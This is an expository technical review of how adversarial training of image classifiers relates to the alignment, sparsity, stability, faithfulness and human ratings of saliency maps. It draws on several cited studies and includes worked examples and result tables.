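Against $\ell_2$ attacks, the best gradient in the two-pixel example was a copy of the image. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, build a measure on this observation. For a binary classifier with score $\Psi$, they define the alignment

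$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x\cdot\nabla\Psi(x)|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|_2}.$$

The alignment is the normalised inner product of image and gradient multiplied by the image's length, so the two measures rank networks in the same order on any given image. For a linear classifier without a bias, $\nabla\Psi = w$ and the alignment equals the $\ell_2$ distance to the decision boundary.

With more than two classes, the attacker has to make some logit $\Psi_j$ overtake the logit $\Psi_i$ of the predicted class. Write $\Delta_j = \Psi_i - \Psi_j$ for the lead of the predicted class over class $j$. If the network were linear around the image, the distance to the nearest boundary would be

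$$\tilde\rho(x) = \min_{j\ne i}\frac{\Delta_j(x)}{\|\nabla\Delta_j(x)\|_2},$$

which Etmann and colleagues call the linearised robustness. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so the formula is exact when the piece around $x$ extends as far as the boundary. For most real images it is only an estimate.

A theorem of Euler's connects this estimate to the alignment. If a network has linear layers, ReLUs and no bias terms, then multiplying the image by a positive number $a$ multiplies the output of every layer by $a$, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(at) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$. Every logit therefore satisfies $\Psi(ax) = a\Psi(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ and setting $a = 1$ gives

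$$x\cdot\nabla\Psi(x) = \Psi(x).$$

Now let $j$ be the class that gives the minimum above, and apply this to $\Delta_j$:

$$\tilde\rho(x) = \frac{\Delta_j(x)}{\|\nabla\Delta_j(x)\|_2} = \frac{x\cdot\nabla\Delta_j(x)}{\|\nabla\Delta_j(x)\|_2} = \alpha^\dagger(x).$$

The last quantity, the binarised alignment, is the alignment of a map that explains why the network chose class $i$ over class $j$.

A small network illustrates the theorem. Let the difference between the logits be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. At (3, 4), this difference is 7 − 1 = 6, and its gradient is (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0). The inner product of the image and the gradient is also 6, so the alignment is 6/2 = 3. The nearest point on the boundary is (0, 4), which is also 3 away.

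For networks without biases, this result means that higher binarised alignment on an image implies higher linearised robustness there, and vice versa. But it holds only for $\ell_2$ attacks and for the difference between two logits. It doesn't cover the ordinary map of a single logit, because adding the same function of the input to every logit can change that map without changing a prediction.

Most networks do have biases. Scaling the image and all the biases $b_k$ together still scales the output, and Euler's theorem then gives

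$$\Psi_i(x) = x\cdot\nabla_x\Psi_i(x) + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial\Psi_i(x)}{\partial b_k}.$$

Write $g^\dagger$ for the gradient of the difference between the two logits and $\beta^\dagger$ for the difference between their bias sums. Then

$$\tilde\rho(x) = \left|\frac{x\cdot g^\dagger}{\|g^\dagger\|_2} + \frac{\beta^\dagger}{\|g^\dagger\|_2}\right| \;\le\; \alpha^\dagger(x) + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|_2}.$$

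The inequality sets an upper limit on robustness. A very robust network must therefore have either high alignment or a large bias term, but a network with high alignment may still have hardly any robustness. For example, adding a bias of −4 to the linear classifier with weights (0.6, 0.8) lowers the score of (3, 4) from 5 to 1. The distance to the boundary also falls from 5 to 1, but the alignment stays at 5 because the gradient hasn't changed. The bound is 9, which is true but too loose to be useful here. Alignment and robustness have to be close only when the bias term is small.

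Moving from the binarised map to the ordinary map of the predicted class loosens the bound further:

$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \alpha(x) + \|x\|_2\cdot\|\bar g^\dagger - \bar g\|_2 + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|_2},$$

where $\bar g$ and $\bar g^\dagger$ are the gradients of $\Psi_i$ and of the difference, both scaled to length 1. If the two gradients are at right angles, the middle term is about $1.4\,\|x\|_2$. The alignment itself can never exceed $\|x\|_2$, so in that case the bound says little about it.

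Etmann and colleagues also derive a bound without a separate bias term. They move the image along $g^\dagger$ to a new point, $\xi = x + \beta^\dagger g^\dagger/\|g^\dagger\|_2^2$, where the alignment with $g^\dagger$ equals the linearised robustness at $x$. In the example with a bias of −4, $\xi$ is (0.6, 0.8), and both quantities are 1. But users see the saliency map at $x$, and in a nonlinear network the gradient at $\xi$ may be quite different.

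Alignment also depends on pixel encoding. Suppose preprocessing subtracts 3 from every value. The image (3, 4) becomes (0, 1), and a classifier with weights (0.6, 0.8) needs a bias of 4.2 to make the same decisions as before. The boundary is still 5 away, but the alignment drops from 5 to 0.8. Etmann and colleagues caution that alignment changes with colour space, shifts and normalisation, so two networks need the same preprocessing for their alignment to be comparable. In their ImageNet experiments, median alignment rose with median robustness, but alignment and robustness had no visible correlation across the images of a single network.

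### Sparse gradients in two-layer networks

For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the linear theory predicts sparse gradients instead of image-like ones. Lunk and colleagues extend the prediction to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units,

$$f(x) = b_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{m} a_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k\cdot x + b_k),$$

which sort images into two classes, 0 and 1. Their training objective has three parts: the average loss on $n$ training images, a penalty for vulnerability, and $\lambda$ times the usual weight decay, $\tfrac12\sum_k(a_k^2 + \|w_k\|_2^2)$. The vulnerability penalty is

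$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{i:\,y_i=0}\Big(\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} f(x_i+\delta) - f(x_i)\Big) + \sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\Big(f(x_i) - \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} f(x_i+\delta)\Big)\Big].$$

The objective measures how far an attacker could push each score towards the wrong class, while standard adversarial training measures how far the attacker could raise the loss. The two agree if the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is $|f(x)-y|$. For an image of class 0, the loss is then $f$ itself, and the worst loss is $f$ plus the largest rise in $f$. The two differ with cross-entropy, so the objective is closely related to adversarial training but not equivalent to it.

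The idea comes from *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021), which studies classifiers that can draw any boundary. If each answer is scored only as right or wrong, an attack adds errors only among correctly classified images within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. The amount of data in this strip, divided by $\varepsilon$, behaves like the length of the boundary, with more weight where data are dense. Adversarial training therefore favours a boundary that is accurate, short and away from dense regions. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2022) analyses what happens to this length as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

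Lunk and colleagues do the same for networks trained on a finite number of images. In their theorem, the numbers of images and hidden units go to infinity while $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ go to zero, with $\lambda/\varepsilon$ approaching a positive constant $\alpha$ (which has nothing to do with alignment). The trained networks, or at least a subsequence of them, then converge to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it has the smallest value of

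$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,\big(\mu_0(x)+\mu_1(x)\big)\,dx \;+\; \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B},$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ describe how common each image is in each class. The first term is the average size of the input gradient, measured in the dual norm. The second term, the Barron semi-norm, measures complexity as the least weight decay with which an infinitely wide network can represent $f$.

In this limit, both penalties become negligible compared with the loss, so accuracy takes priority. The penalties affect only what the data don't determine, such as where to put the boundary in a region where both classes are equally likely. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the dual norm is the $\ell_1$ norm. In such a region of a two-pixel dataset, the team's boundaries were parallel to the axes for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and diagonal for $\ell_2$ attacks.

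The theorem does not count the gradient components close to zero. Lunk and colleagues infer sparsity from the known tendency of $\ell_1$ penalties to produce it, and a boundary across a square shows how strong that tendency is. If the data are spread evenly, the $\ell_1$ penalty on a boundary that never doubles back is its horizontal extent plus its vertical extent. A level line from the left side to the right has a penalty of 1, and a line that rises by 0.1 has a penalty of 1.1. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the tilted line's penalty would be only 1.005. So $\ell_1$ discourages even a slight tilt, and the gradient of a level boundary is nonzero for only one pixel. But if the data force the boundary to run from one corner to the opposite one, a diagonal line and a staircase both have a penalty of 2, so the $\ell_1$ term does not favor the staircase, even though its gradients are sparser.

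The complexity term can work against sparsity. For a linear classifier, the two terms become $\|w\|_1 + \alpha\|w\|_2$. Suppose again that the image (3, 4) must have a score of 1. The sparse solution (0, 0.25) is best when $\alpha$ is at most one third. Above that value, the best weights use both pixels, and their direction approaches that of the image as $\alpha$ grows.

The integral is also an average over images, so the classifier may have a zero gradient on many images and a sparse gradient only on those near the boundary. A zero gradient gives a blank map, which is perfectly sparse under a threshold measure but has an undefined Hoyer index. If the gradient is merely tiny, the Hoyer index can take any value.

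The theorem needs several assumptions. The loss must not change too fast with the score, which is true of cross-entropy, and a constant answer must be clearly worse than the best classifier. A function of finite complexity must achieve the lowest loss, and training must come very close to the minimum of the objective. The densities must be continuous, and every image in the domain must have some chance of occurring, including pure static. Finally, the budget must not shrink too quickly:

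$$\frac{(\log n)^{3/2}}{\varepsilon\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon\sqrt m} \to 0 .$$

This condition holds, for example, when $m = n$ and $\varepsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$. With a million training images, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the first fraction is still about 5, so ordinary datasets are far from this limit.

The theorem does not cover deep networks or the original adversarial training objective with cross-entropy. Lunk and colleagues expect their results to extend to more than two classes and perhaps to deep residual networks, but they haven't proved either. They also leave open the case in which weight decay vanishes faster than the budget. The theorem describes how the training objective affects the gradient, and it does not cover networks whose gradients are sparse for some other reason.

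### Gradients that resemble real images

People often describe the gradients of robust networks as recognisable, with visible fur or feathers, which sparsity does not explain. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a different explanation. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, but nearly all combinations of them look like static. The paper assumes that real images lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. A small step along the manifold might turn a dog's head slightly, whereas a step off it adds static.

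At an image $x$, let $P_x$ be the projection onto the directions along the manifold. Add a little Gaussian noise $u$, and let $u_{\text{off}}$ be the part of it that points off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues compare two ratios:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\|\nabla f(x) - P_x\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}.$$

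The first ratio is the share of the network's sensitivity to noise that comes from off-manifold noise, and the second is the share of the gradient that points off the manifold. The two ratios provably become equal as the noise shrinks. For tiny noise $u$, the change in $f$ is $\nabla f\cdot u$, whose average square is the noise variance times $\|\nabla f\|_2^2$, and off-manifold noise changes $f$ only through the off-manifold part of the gradient.

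The equivalence holds in both directions, but it concerns relative sensitivity to random noise, not distance to the decision boundary. Suppose the manifold is the line through (0, 0) and (3, 4), which contains darker and brighter copies of one picture. The gradient (0.6, 0.8) lies entirely along this line. A bias of −4.9 leaves the gradient unchanged but puts the boundary only 0.1 away from the image (3, 4). A gradient can therefore look exactly like the data even when a very small change to the image can fool the classifier.

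The example also shows that sparse gradients need not be image-like. By the second ratio, 36% of the gradient (0, 1) and 64% of the gradient (1, 0) point off the manifold, so the best gradient against $\ell_\infty$ attacks is less image-like than the dense one.

A further theorem concerns the best possible classifier, which knows the true density $p(x\mid i)$ of every class. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of its log-probability is

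$$\nabla\log p(i\mid x) = \nabla\log p(x\mid i) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid j).$$

Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, such as a background unrelated to the label. If the distractor contributes the same vector $d(x)$ to the gradient for every class, its part of the expression is $d(x) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,d(x)$, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. The optimal classifier's gradient then shows only the signal. They have to assume that the data include some noise, because the densities would otherwise be undefined off the manifold.

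The proof assumes that the distractor's contribution is the same for every class, which can fail if the signal's position varies between images. In Shah and colleagues' ten-number images, a 1 or −1 appears in any of the first five positions. Suppose each number also has a little Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. For an image with a 1 in the third position, the gradient of the optimal log-odds is about $1/\sigma^2$ at that position and a quarter of this at each of the other four, because a higher number there is slight evidence against a −1 having been placed there. The optimal map is cleaner than that of Shah and colleagues' standard network, which was equally bright at all five positions, but it still shows some gradient at the four positions without the signal.

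Some tasks have no distractor. When the classes are many and varied, the background may also carry information about the label. Srinivas and colleagues point out that even an optimal classifier's gradient may highlight the entire image in such cases.

None of this yet explains why robust training should bring a real network closer to the optimal one. Srinivas and colleagues state this as a hypothesis and argue for it from a penalty on the squared size of the gradient, which splits into two parts:

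$$\lambda\|\nabla f\|_2^2 = \lambda\|\nabla_{\text{on}} f\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|_2^2 .$$

The network must respond to changes along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so reducing the part of the gradient along the manifold raises the loss. The training images all lie on the manifold, so classifying them doesn't require responding to changes off it, and the off-manifold part of the gradient can shrink with little increase in the loss.

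This is easy to verify for a linear model. If every training image is a multiple of (3, 4), the weights $(0.6, 0.8) + c\,(0.8, -0.6)$ give the same scores for any $c$. Penalising the $\ell_2$ norm sets $c$ to zero and leaves weights that resemble the images. Penalising the $\ell_1$ norm selects (0, 1.25), which is sparse and partly off the manifold. The argument therefore fits $\ell_2$ attacks better than $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Srinivas and colleagues used $\ell_2$ attacks for their adversarial training.

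To test the hypothesis, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust methods at different strengths. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to make a 128-dimensional estimate of the manifold. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it. Stronger robust training steadily reduced sensitivity off the manifold and at first barely affected sensitivity along it. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

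Srinivas and colleagues also compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates $\nabla\log p(x)$. As robust training became stronger, the similarity rose to a peak and then declined. Past the peak, the network continued to become less sensitive to changes in the image, but its gradients became less image-like. So if two networks had the same kind of robust training, the less robust one could still have the clearer map. The diffusion model is only a stand-in for the optimal classifier, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training reduces off-manifold sensitivity.

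This account and the theorem by Lunk and colleagues make incompatible assumptions about the data. One assumes that all images lie on a thin surface, and the other that every possible image has some chance of occurring. Each may be a reasonable simplification, but they can't simply be combined to explain gradients that are both sparse and image-like.

### From a sparse gradient back to robustness

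A proof that robust training yields sparse gradients does not show that a network with sparse gradients is robust. For example, a linear classifier with weights (0, 1) has a gradient with only one nonzero entry, but on the image (3, 0.1), changing the second pixel by just over 0.1 reverses its decision. With the dense weights (0.6, 0.8), an attacker who changes both pixels equally has to change each by about 1.34.

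Sparsity could still be useful evidence if it were rare among fragile networks. Suppose that nine in ten robust networks have sparse maps. A sparse map is then strong evidence of robustness if only one in ten fragile networks has one, but no evidence if nine in ten do, which could happen if their layers raise similarities to a power, as sharpened cosine similarity does. The theorems about sparsity assume robust training, so they don't establish what proportion of fragile networks have sparse maps.

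## What happens to the maps when networks are made robust

Experiments on trained networks mostly agree with the theory. When researchers make a network more robust, its gradients usually look cleaner. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, drew attention to this effect. The team coloured each pixel by the gradient of the loss. For adversarially trained networks, the bright areas followed edges and other features that people notice. Researchers had previously needed additional techniques to get similar maps from a standard network. The result was unexpected because adversarial training is not designed to make gradients readable.

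*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Ross and Doshi-Velez, used a different method, which penalises large input gradients during training. It also included a test in which people judged altered images of digits rather than saliency maps. An attack had altered each image so that a network would misclassify it as another digit, and participants chose the digit it most plausibly showed. The attacks targeted standard networks, gradient-penalised networks, and distilled networks, which are trained on the output probabilities of an earlier network. Those on gradient-penalised networks fooled people most often, especially on MNIST.

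This kind of attack follows the network's gradients, so the study suggests that the penalised networks' gradients pointed towards shapes that people also recognise. One participant said that the changes felt "more intentional". The statistical evidence is modest. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), which describes the same study, compares how often people found the mistakes of standard and penalised networks unreasonable. The p-values for the difference were 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, notes that claims about robust networks matching human perception still rested mostly on pictures, and that confirming them would require experiments with human subjects.

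### Alignment across networks and across images

Etmann and colleagues replaced the pictures with a measurement. Etmann and colleagues trained networks with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x)\|_2^2,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives a more robust network. They trained 16 small networks on MNIST, with $\lambda$ between 10 and 180,000. They also took a ResNet-50 that had already learned ImageNet and fine-tuned it with seven values of $\lambda$, from $10^4$ to $10^7$. For each network, they attacked 1,000 validation images and recorded how large a change, in the $\ell_2$ norm, each attack needed to alter the prediction.

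On ImageNet, the median alignment between image and gradient rose clearly with the median robustness for each of the three attacks the team used. On MNIST it also rose, but then levelled off. Within a single MNIST network, images with higher alignment were also harder to attack, but no ImageNet network in the series showed a visible correlation between the two. Poor estimates of robustness can't explain this difference, because the linearised robustness used for the comparison agreed closely, image by image, with the result of a strong attack on both datasets.

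A small example with invented numbers shows how alignment can be higher in more robust networks yet unrelated to robustness within each network.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, robustness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Network A, alignment | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Network B, robustness | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Network B, alignment | 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

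Network B has twice the median robustness and twice the median alignment of Network A, but within each network the correlation between robustness and alignment across images is exactly zero. Someone who saw only the two maps of image 1 would choose Network A as the more robust, even though it is easier to fool on every image.

Etmann and colleagues give a statistical explanation of the ImageNet result. They scaled each gradient to length 1 and took its inner product with the image. The median product was about zero, so roughly half were positive and half negative. Alignment ignores the sign, so its median measures how widely the products spread around zero, and they spread more widely in more robust networks. This pattern describes the whole collection of images and doesn't imply that the images with the largest products are the ones that resist attack.

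The strength of the link also depends on how nearly linear the network is. In the ImageNet series, the binarised alignment rose from less than 55% of the theoretical upper limit on robustness to almost 85%. The team conjectures that the penalty made these networks more linear, and that alignment rose partly because they came closer to the simple case in which alignment and robustness are equal. On MNIST the opposite happened. Once the median robustness passed about 2.4, the part of the score that varies with the image suddenly stopped being dominant, and the alignment levelled off at around the same point.

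A few pictures are therefore weak evidence for comparing two networks, even where the average relationship is real. A median over 1,000 images put the ImageNet networks in the right order, but three maps in a published figure might not, particularly if somebody chose them for their clarity. A clear map of one photograph also does not show that the prediction for that photograph is hard to change. The networks in each series differed only in the strength of one penalty, and Etmann and colleagues leave open whether other ways of making a network robust would have the same effect.

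### Sparsity and the norm of the attack

Adversarial training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks makes gradients sparser in practice, as the theory predicts. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several attack budgets and five random seeds for each. Larger budgets lowered clean accuracy and raised accuracy under PGD. They also produced gradients with a smaller average $\ell_1$ norm and more components below each threshold. The results hardly varied between seeds, and the ResNet-50 networks that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

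The Hoyer index, which ignores the gradient's scale, also rose with the budget. For two-layer networks that distinguish frogs from ships, Lunk and colleagues report an index of about 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay. It was 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with the vulnerability penalty in their theorem.

When the team trained with $\ell_2$ attacks instead, the Hoyer index of the ResNet-18 gradients did not change significantly, and even fell slightly as the attack budget grew. Clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient all changed, so the training clearly had an effect. A robust network therefore need not have a sparse map. The team might have missed this if they had measured sparsity only with a threshold, because any shrinking of the gradients would have counted as sparsity.

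This result is consistent with Chalasani and colleagues' finding that attributions become sparser after adversarial training with $\ell_\infty$ attacks. They computed the Gini index for integrated gradients and for DeepSHAP, another attribution method that compares the image with a baseline. Maps are thus sparser after $\ell_\infty$ training on two scale-free measures and with several attribution methods, but this doesn't extend to robustness in general, because a network with a diffuse map may still resist $\ell_2$ attacks very well.

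Sparse maps can also appear for classes that aren't in the picture. Lunk and colleagues computed the gradients of the "goldfish" and "tennis ball" logits for a photograph of a hummingbird. The standard network's maps were noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks were sparser and more structured. This is only one photograph, but the result suggests that a clean map is a general property of the network's gradients, not a sign that the network has detected evidence for the class.

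### Stability of the maps

Even a sharp map is of little use if it changes completely when the image changes slightly. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) examined whether robust training makes maps more stable. They compared standard and $\ell_\infty$-trained networks on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They also trained a third version of each network with an extra block near its input. This block blurs the feature maps and adds a learned mixture of the blurred maps to the originals.

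The table gives accuracy in per cent, followed by two measurements of the input gradient, averaged over 1,000 images that all three versions classified correctly. The last column is relative output stability, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Gini index | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Standard | 89.9 | 9.5 | 0.54 | 11.03 |
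| | Adversarial | 79.9 | 67.7 | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | Adversarial, with blurring | 80.3 | 66.8 | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.9 | 4.8 | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5 | 54.3 | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | Adversarial, with blurring | 80.8 | 53.9 | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Standard | 96.3 | 1.6 | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8 | 12.2 | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial, with blurring | 66.6 | 13.5 | 0.54 | 2.77 |

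Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three datasets, though only slightly on ImageNette. The maps are gradients of a single logit, for which the theory makes no direct prediction.

The results for stability depend on how one measures it. Bhusal and colleagues first added random noise to each image, kept only the noisy versions with an unchanged prediction, and compared the maps before and after. The maps of adversarially trained networks changed less on every dataset, and those of the networks with the blurring block changed less still. But the relative output stability got worse. For a map $\phi$ and logits $z$, it is

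$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'}\; \frac{\big\|\big(\phi(x)-\phi(x')\big)/\phi(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)},$$

where $x'$ can be any nearby image with the same predicted class, and the small number $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by almost zero. The measure is high if the map changes a lot while the logits hardly change. Adversarial training raised it for the input gradient and for integrated gradients on all three datasets. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that a robust network's explanation can fluctuate even though its output stays nearly the same.

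The two results don't contradict each other, because only the relative output stability divides by the change in the logits. Suppose a small change to the image alters a standard network's map by 50% and its logits by 2, a ratio of 0.25. The same change alters a robust network's map by 20% and its logits by 0.5, a ratio of 0.4. A viewer who adds noise to the image would see the robust network's map change less, but its higher ratio counts as less stable. Since robust training is meant to keep the output from changing, it can worsen this score without making the map change more.

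Sparsity may also worsen the score. The numerator divides each pixel's change by its attribution, so an increase from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 1. A sparse map has many values close to zero, where changes are invisible to a viewer. The formula may therefore account for part of the increase in the table, and comparing the numerators alone would help to settle this.

Bhusal and colleagues explain instability by the curvature of the network. Their proof concerns a one-layer network $f(x) = H(w\cdot x)$, whose gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$. Between two images $x$ and $x'$, this gradient changes by at most

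$$\sup_s |H''(s)|\;\|w\|_2^2\;\|x'-x\|_2,$$

so a smoother activation function $H$ and smaller weights give a more stable map. But the gradient of such a network is always a multiple of $w$. The map can become brighter or dimmer from one image to the next, but its pattern never changes, and a viewer who rescales every map to the same brightness would see no difference at all. The proof motivates the blurring block but doesn't describe the changes in pattern that occur in deep networks.

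### Whether the cleaner maps are more faithful

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) warn in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* that a gradient may look meaningful without describing what the network has learned, so they examined the gradients' appearance and accuracy separately.

To explain why the maps look this way, they trained an image generator on each of three datasets and used it to find a realistic counterpart for any image. Then they attacked standard and robust networks and measured how far each altered image lay from its counterpart. Attacks on robust networks produced more realistic images, and the images became more realistic as the attacks used in training got stronger. Since an $\ell_2$ attack follows the gradient of the loss, the gradients of robust networks must point more directly towards other realistic images.

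Kim and colleagues suggest a geometric reason, which they checked on points in a plane. Each class formed a long, narrow cloud. A standard network separated the clouds with a tilted boundary, and the shortest path across it led to a region with no training points. Adversarial training removed the tilt, and attacks then moved the points of one class towards the other cloud.

To test the maps' accuracy, they trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks of increasing strength. They ranked pixels by the gradient of the loss, both alone and multiplied by the image. They ran the remove-and-retrain test and its opposite, keep-and-retrain, which deletes the least important pixels and should leave the retrained network's accuracy high. Maps from networks trained against stronger attacks scored better on both tests, except for the plain-gradient maps of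 $\ell_2$-trained networks in keep-and-retrain.

These results agree with the DiffROAR scores that Shah and colleagues found for robust networks, but they share the weaknesses of retraining tests. In Kim and colleagues' pictures, gradients from $\ell_\infty$ training are very sparse and broken up, while those from $\ell_2$ training are smoother and less sparse. For a given loss of accuracy, the $\ell_2$ networks did better in remove-and-retrain and the $\ell_\infty$ networks in keep-and-retrain. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a difference in what the maps are good at. Blurring alone can improve a remove-and-retrain score, so some of the $\ell_2$ networks' advantage on that test may come from their smoother gradients.

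Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness with ROAD, which replaces pixels with estimates from neighbouring pixels and does not retrain the network. Adversarially trained networks scored higher than standard ones in three of six comparisons, the same in one and slightly lower in two. The largest gain was from 0.42 to 0.49, for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10. On Fashion MNIST, adversarial training made the input gradient much sparser, raising its Gini index from 0.54 to 0.74, but both maps scored 0.01 lower for faithfulness.

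### Maps of skin lesions

Medicine is a harder test because a diagnosis may depend on small variations in colour and texture, and because medical datasets are small. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on 2,400 images to distinguish melanoma from two kinds of benign lesion. They used $\ell_2$ attacks of different strengths.

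The robust networks gave sharper maps, with most of the attribution inside the lesion. For one melanoma, integrated gradients highlighted areas of colour variation, a sign doctors look for. The team judged the maps by eye, and only for images the networks had classified correctly. The team also had to avoid the usual black baseline for integrated gradients because melanomas are dark.

Some maps of robust networks highlighted hairs or dark artefacts, and others were noisy. Networks that differed only in their random seed gave noticeably different maps of the same lesion. Changing the budget changed the maps even more. On one image, the map from the network with a budget of 1 mainly highlighted the hairs, while the maps from networks with larger budgets highlighted the lesion. A budget of 4 gave fairly clear maps for three images and a noisy one for a fourth.

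The best budget also varied with the attribution method. Among the networks shown, the Grad-CAM map stayed on the lesion only at a budget of 1.5, while occlusion worked well only at 4.5. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that each image may have its own best budget, chosen for the clarity of the explanation. But this would mean selecting networks by their maps, so a clear map would no longer be evidence that the network itself was better.

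With budgets of 8 or more, the maps became very noisy again. Srinivas and colleagues found a similar peak on CIFAR-10 with all three kinds of robust training they tried. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, excessively robust networks lost accuracy and their gradients became less image-like.

To recover some accuracy, Margeloiu and colleagues also froze the early layers of a robust network and trained the later layers further on unaltered images. This raised accuracy by 3% over the fully robust network, though it stayed below the standard network's, and made the maps less noisy. They conjecture that robust early layers are enough for a clear map. If so, the network with the most robust training does not have the sharpest map in the series. They didn't report how well the fine-tuned networks resist attack, but ordinary training does nothing to keep the later layers robust.

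### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so it is a good way to test whether networks with sharper maps are better at telling classes apart. In these experiments, the networks with the sharpest maps often made more mistakes on unaltered images, so sharper maps do not reliably indicate better discrimination. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Bhusal and colleagues' networks by about 10 percentage points on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, and by 25.5 points on ImageNette. Kim and colleagues found that scores in the retraining tests fell almost steadily as clean accuracy rose, with the same single exception as before.

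Tsipras and colleagues explain how robustness can lower accuracy, and a simplified dataset shows how this relates to saliency maps. Each image in the dataset consists of 10,001 numbers and belongs to class +1 or −1. The first number equals the class in 95% of images and has the opposite sign in the rest. Each of the other 10,000 numbers is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other.

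A classifier that adds up the 10,000 weak numbers gets a total that averages 300 or −300, with a standard deviation of 100, so it is right 99.9% of the time. Its gradient is equally large at every weak number, so its map is spread evenly over them. If an attacker shifts every number by 0.06 in the wrong direction, the average total changes sign and the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first number is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, and its map has one bright point.

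Both maps are faithful to their classifiers. The sparse map belongs to the robust classifier, which makes about 37 times as many mistakes on unaltered images. The diffuse map shows that the other classifier uses a little evidence from all over the image, which makes it both accurate and fragile. A viewer who mistakes the diffuse map for a sign of confusion would reject the classifier that works better whenever nobody attacks the images.

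People do seem to react this way. Bhusal and colleagues showed maps from their Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without saying which network produced each map. The students rated from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial, with blurring |
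|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Clean accuracy, Fashion MNIST (%) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |

Trust rose by one point from the standard to the adversarially trained networks, while accuracy fell by 10 percentage points. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the one from the network with blurring the most comprehensible, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's, and 15% the standard network's. They therefore favoured the less accurate but much more robust networks, whereas viewers in the study by Selvaraju and colleagues had favoured the more accurate of two networks. The students' answers weren't necessarily mistaken, because they rated single classifications and not whole networks. But a company that chose its network by such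 ratings would double its error rate on ordinary images.

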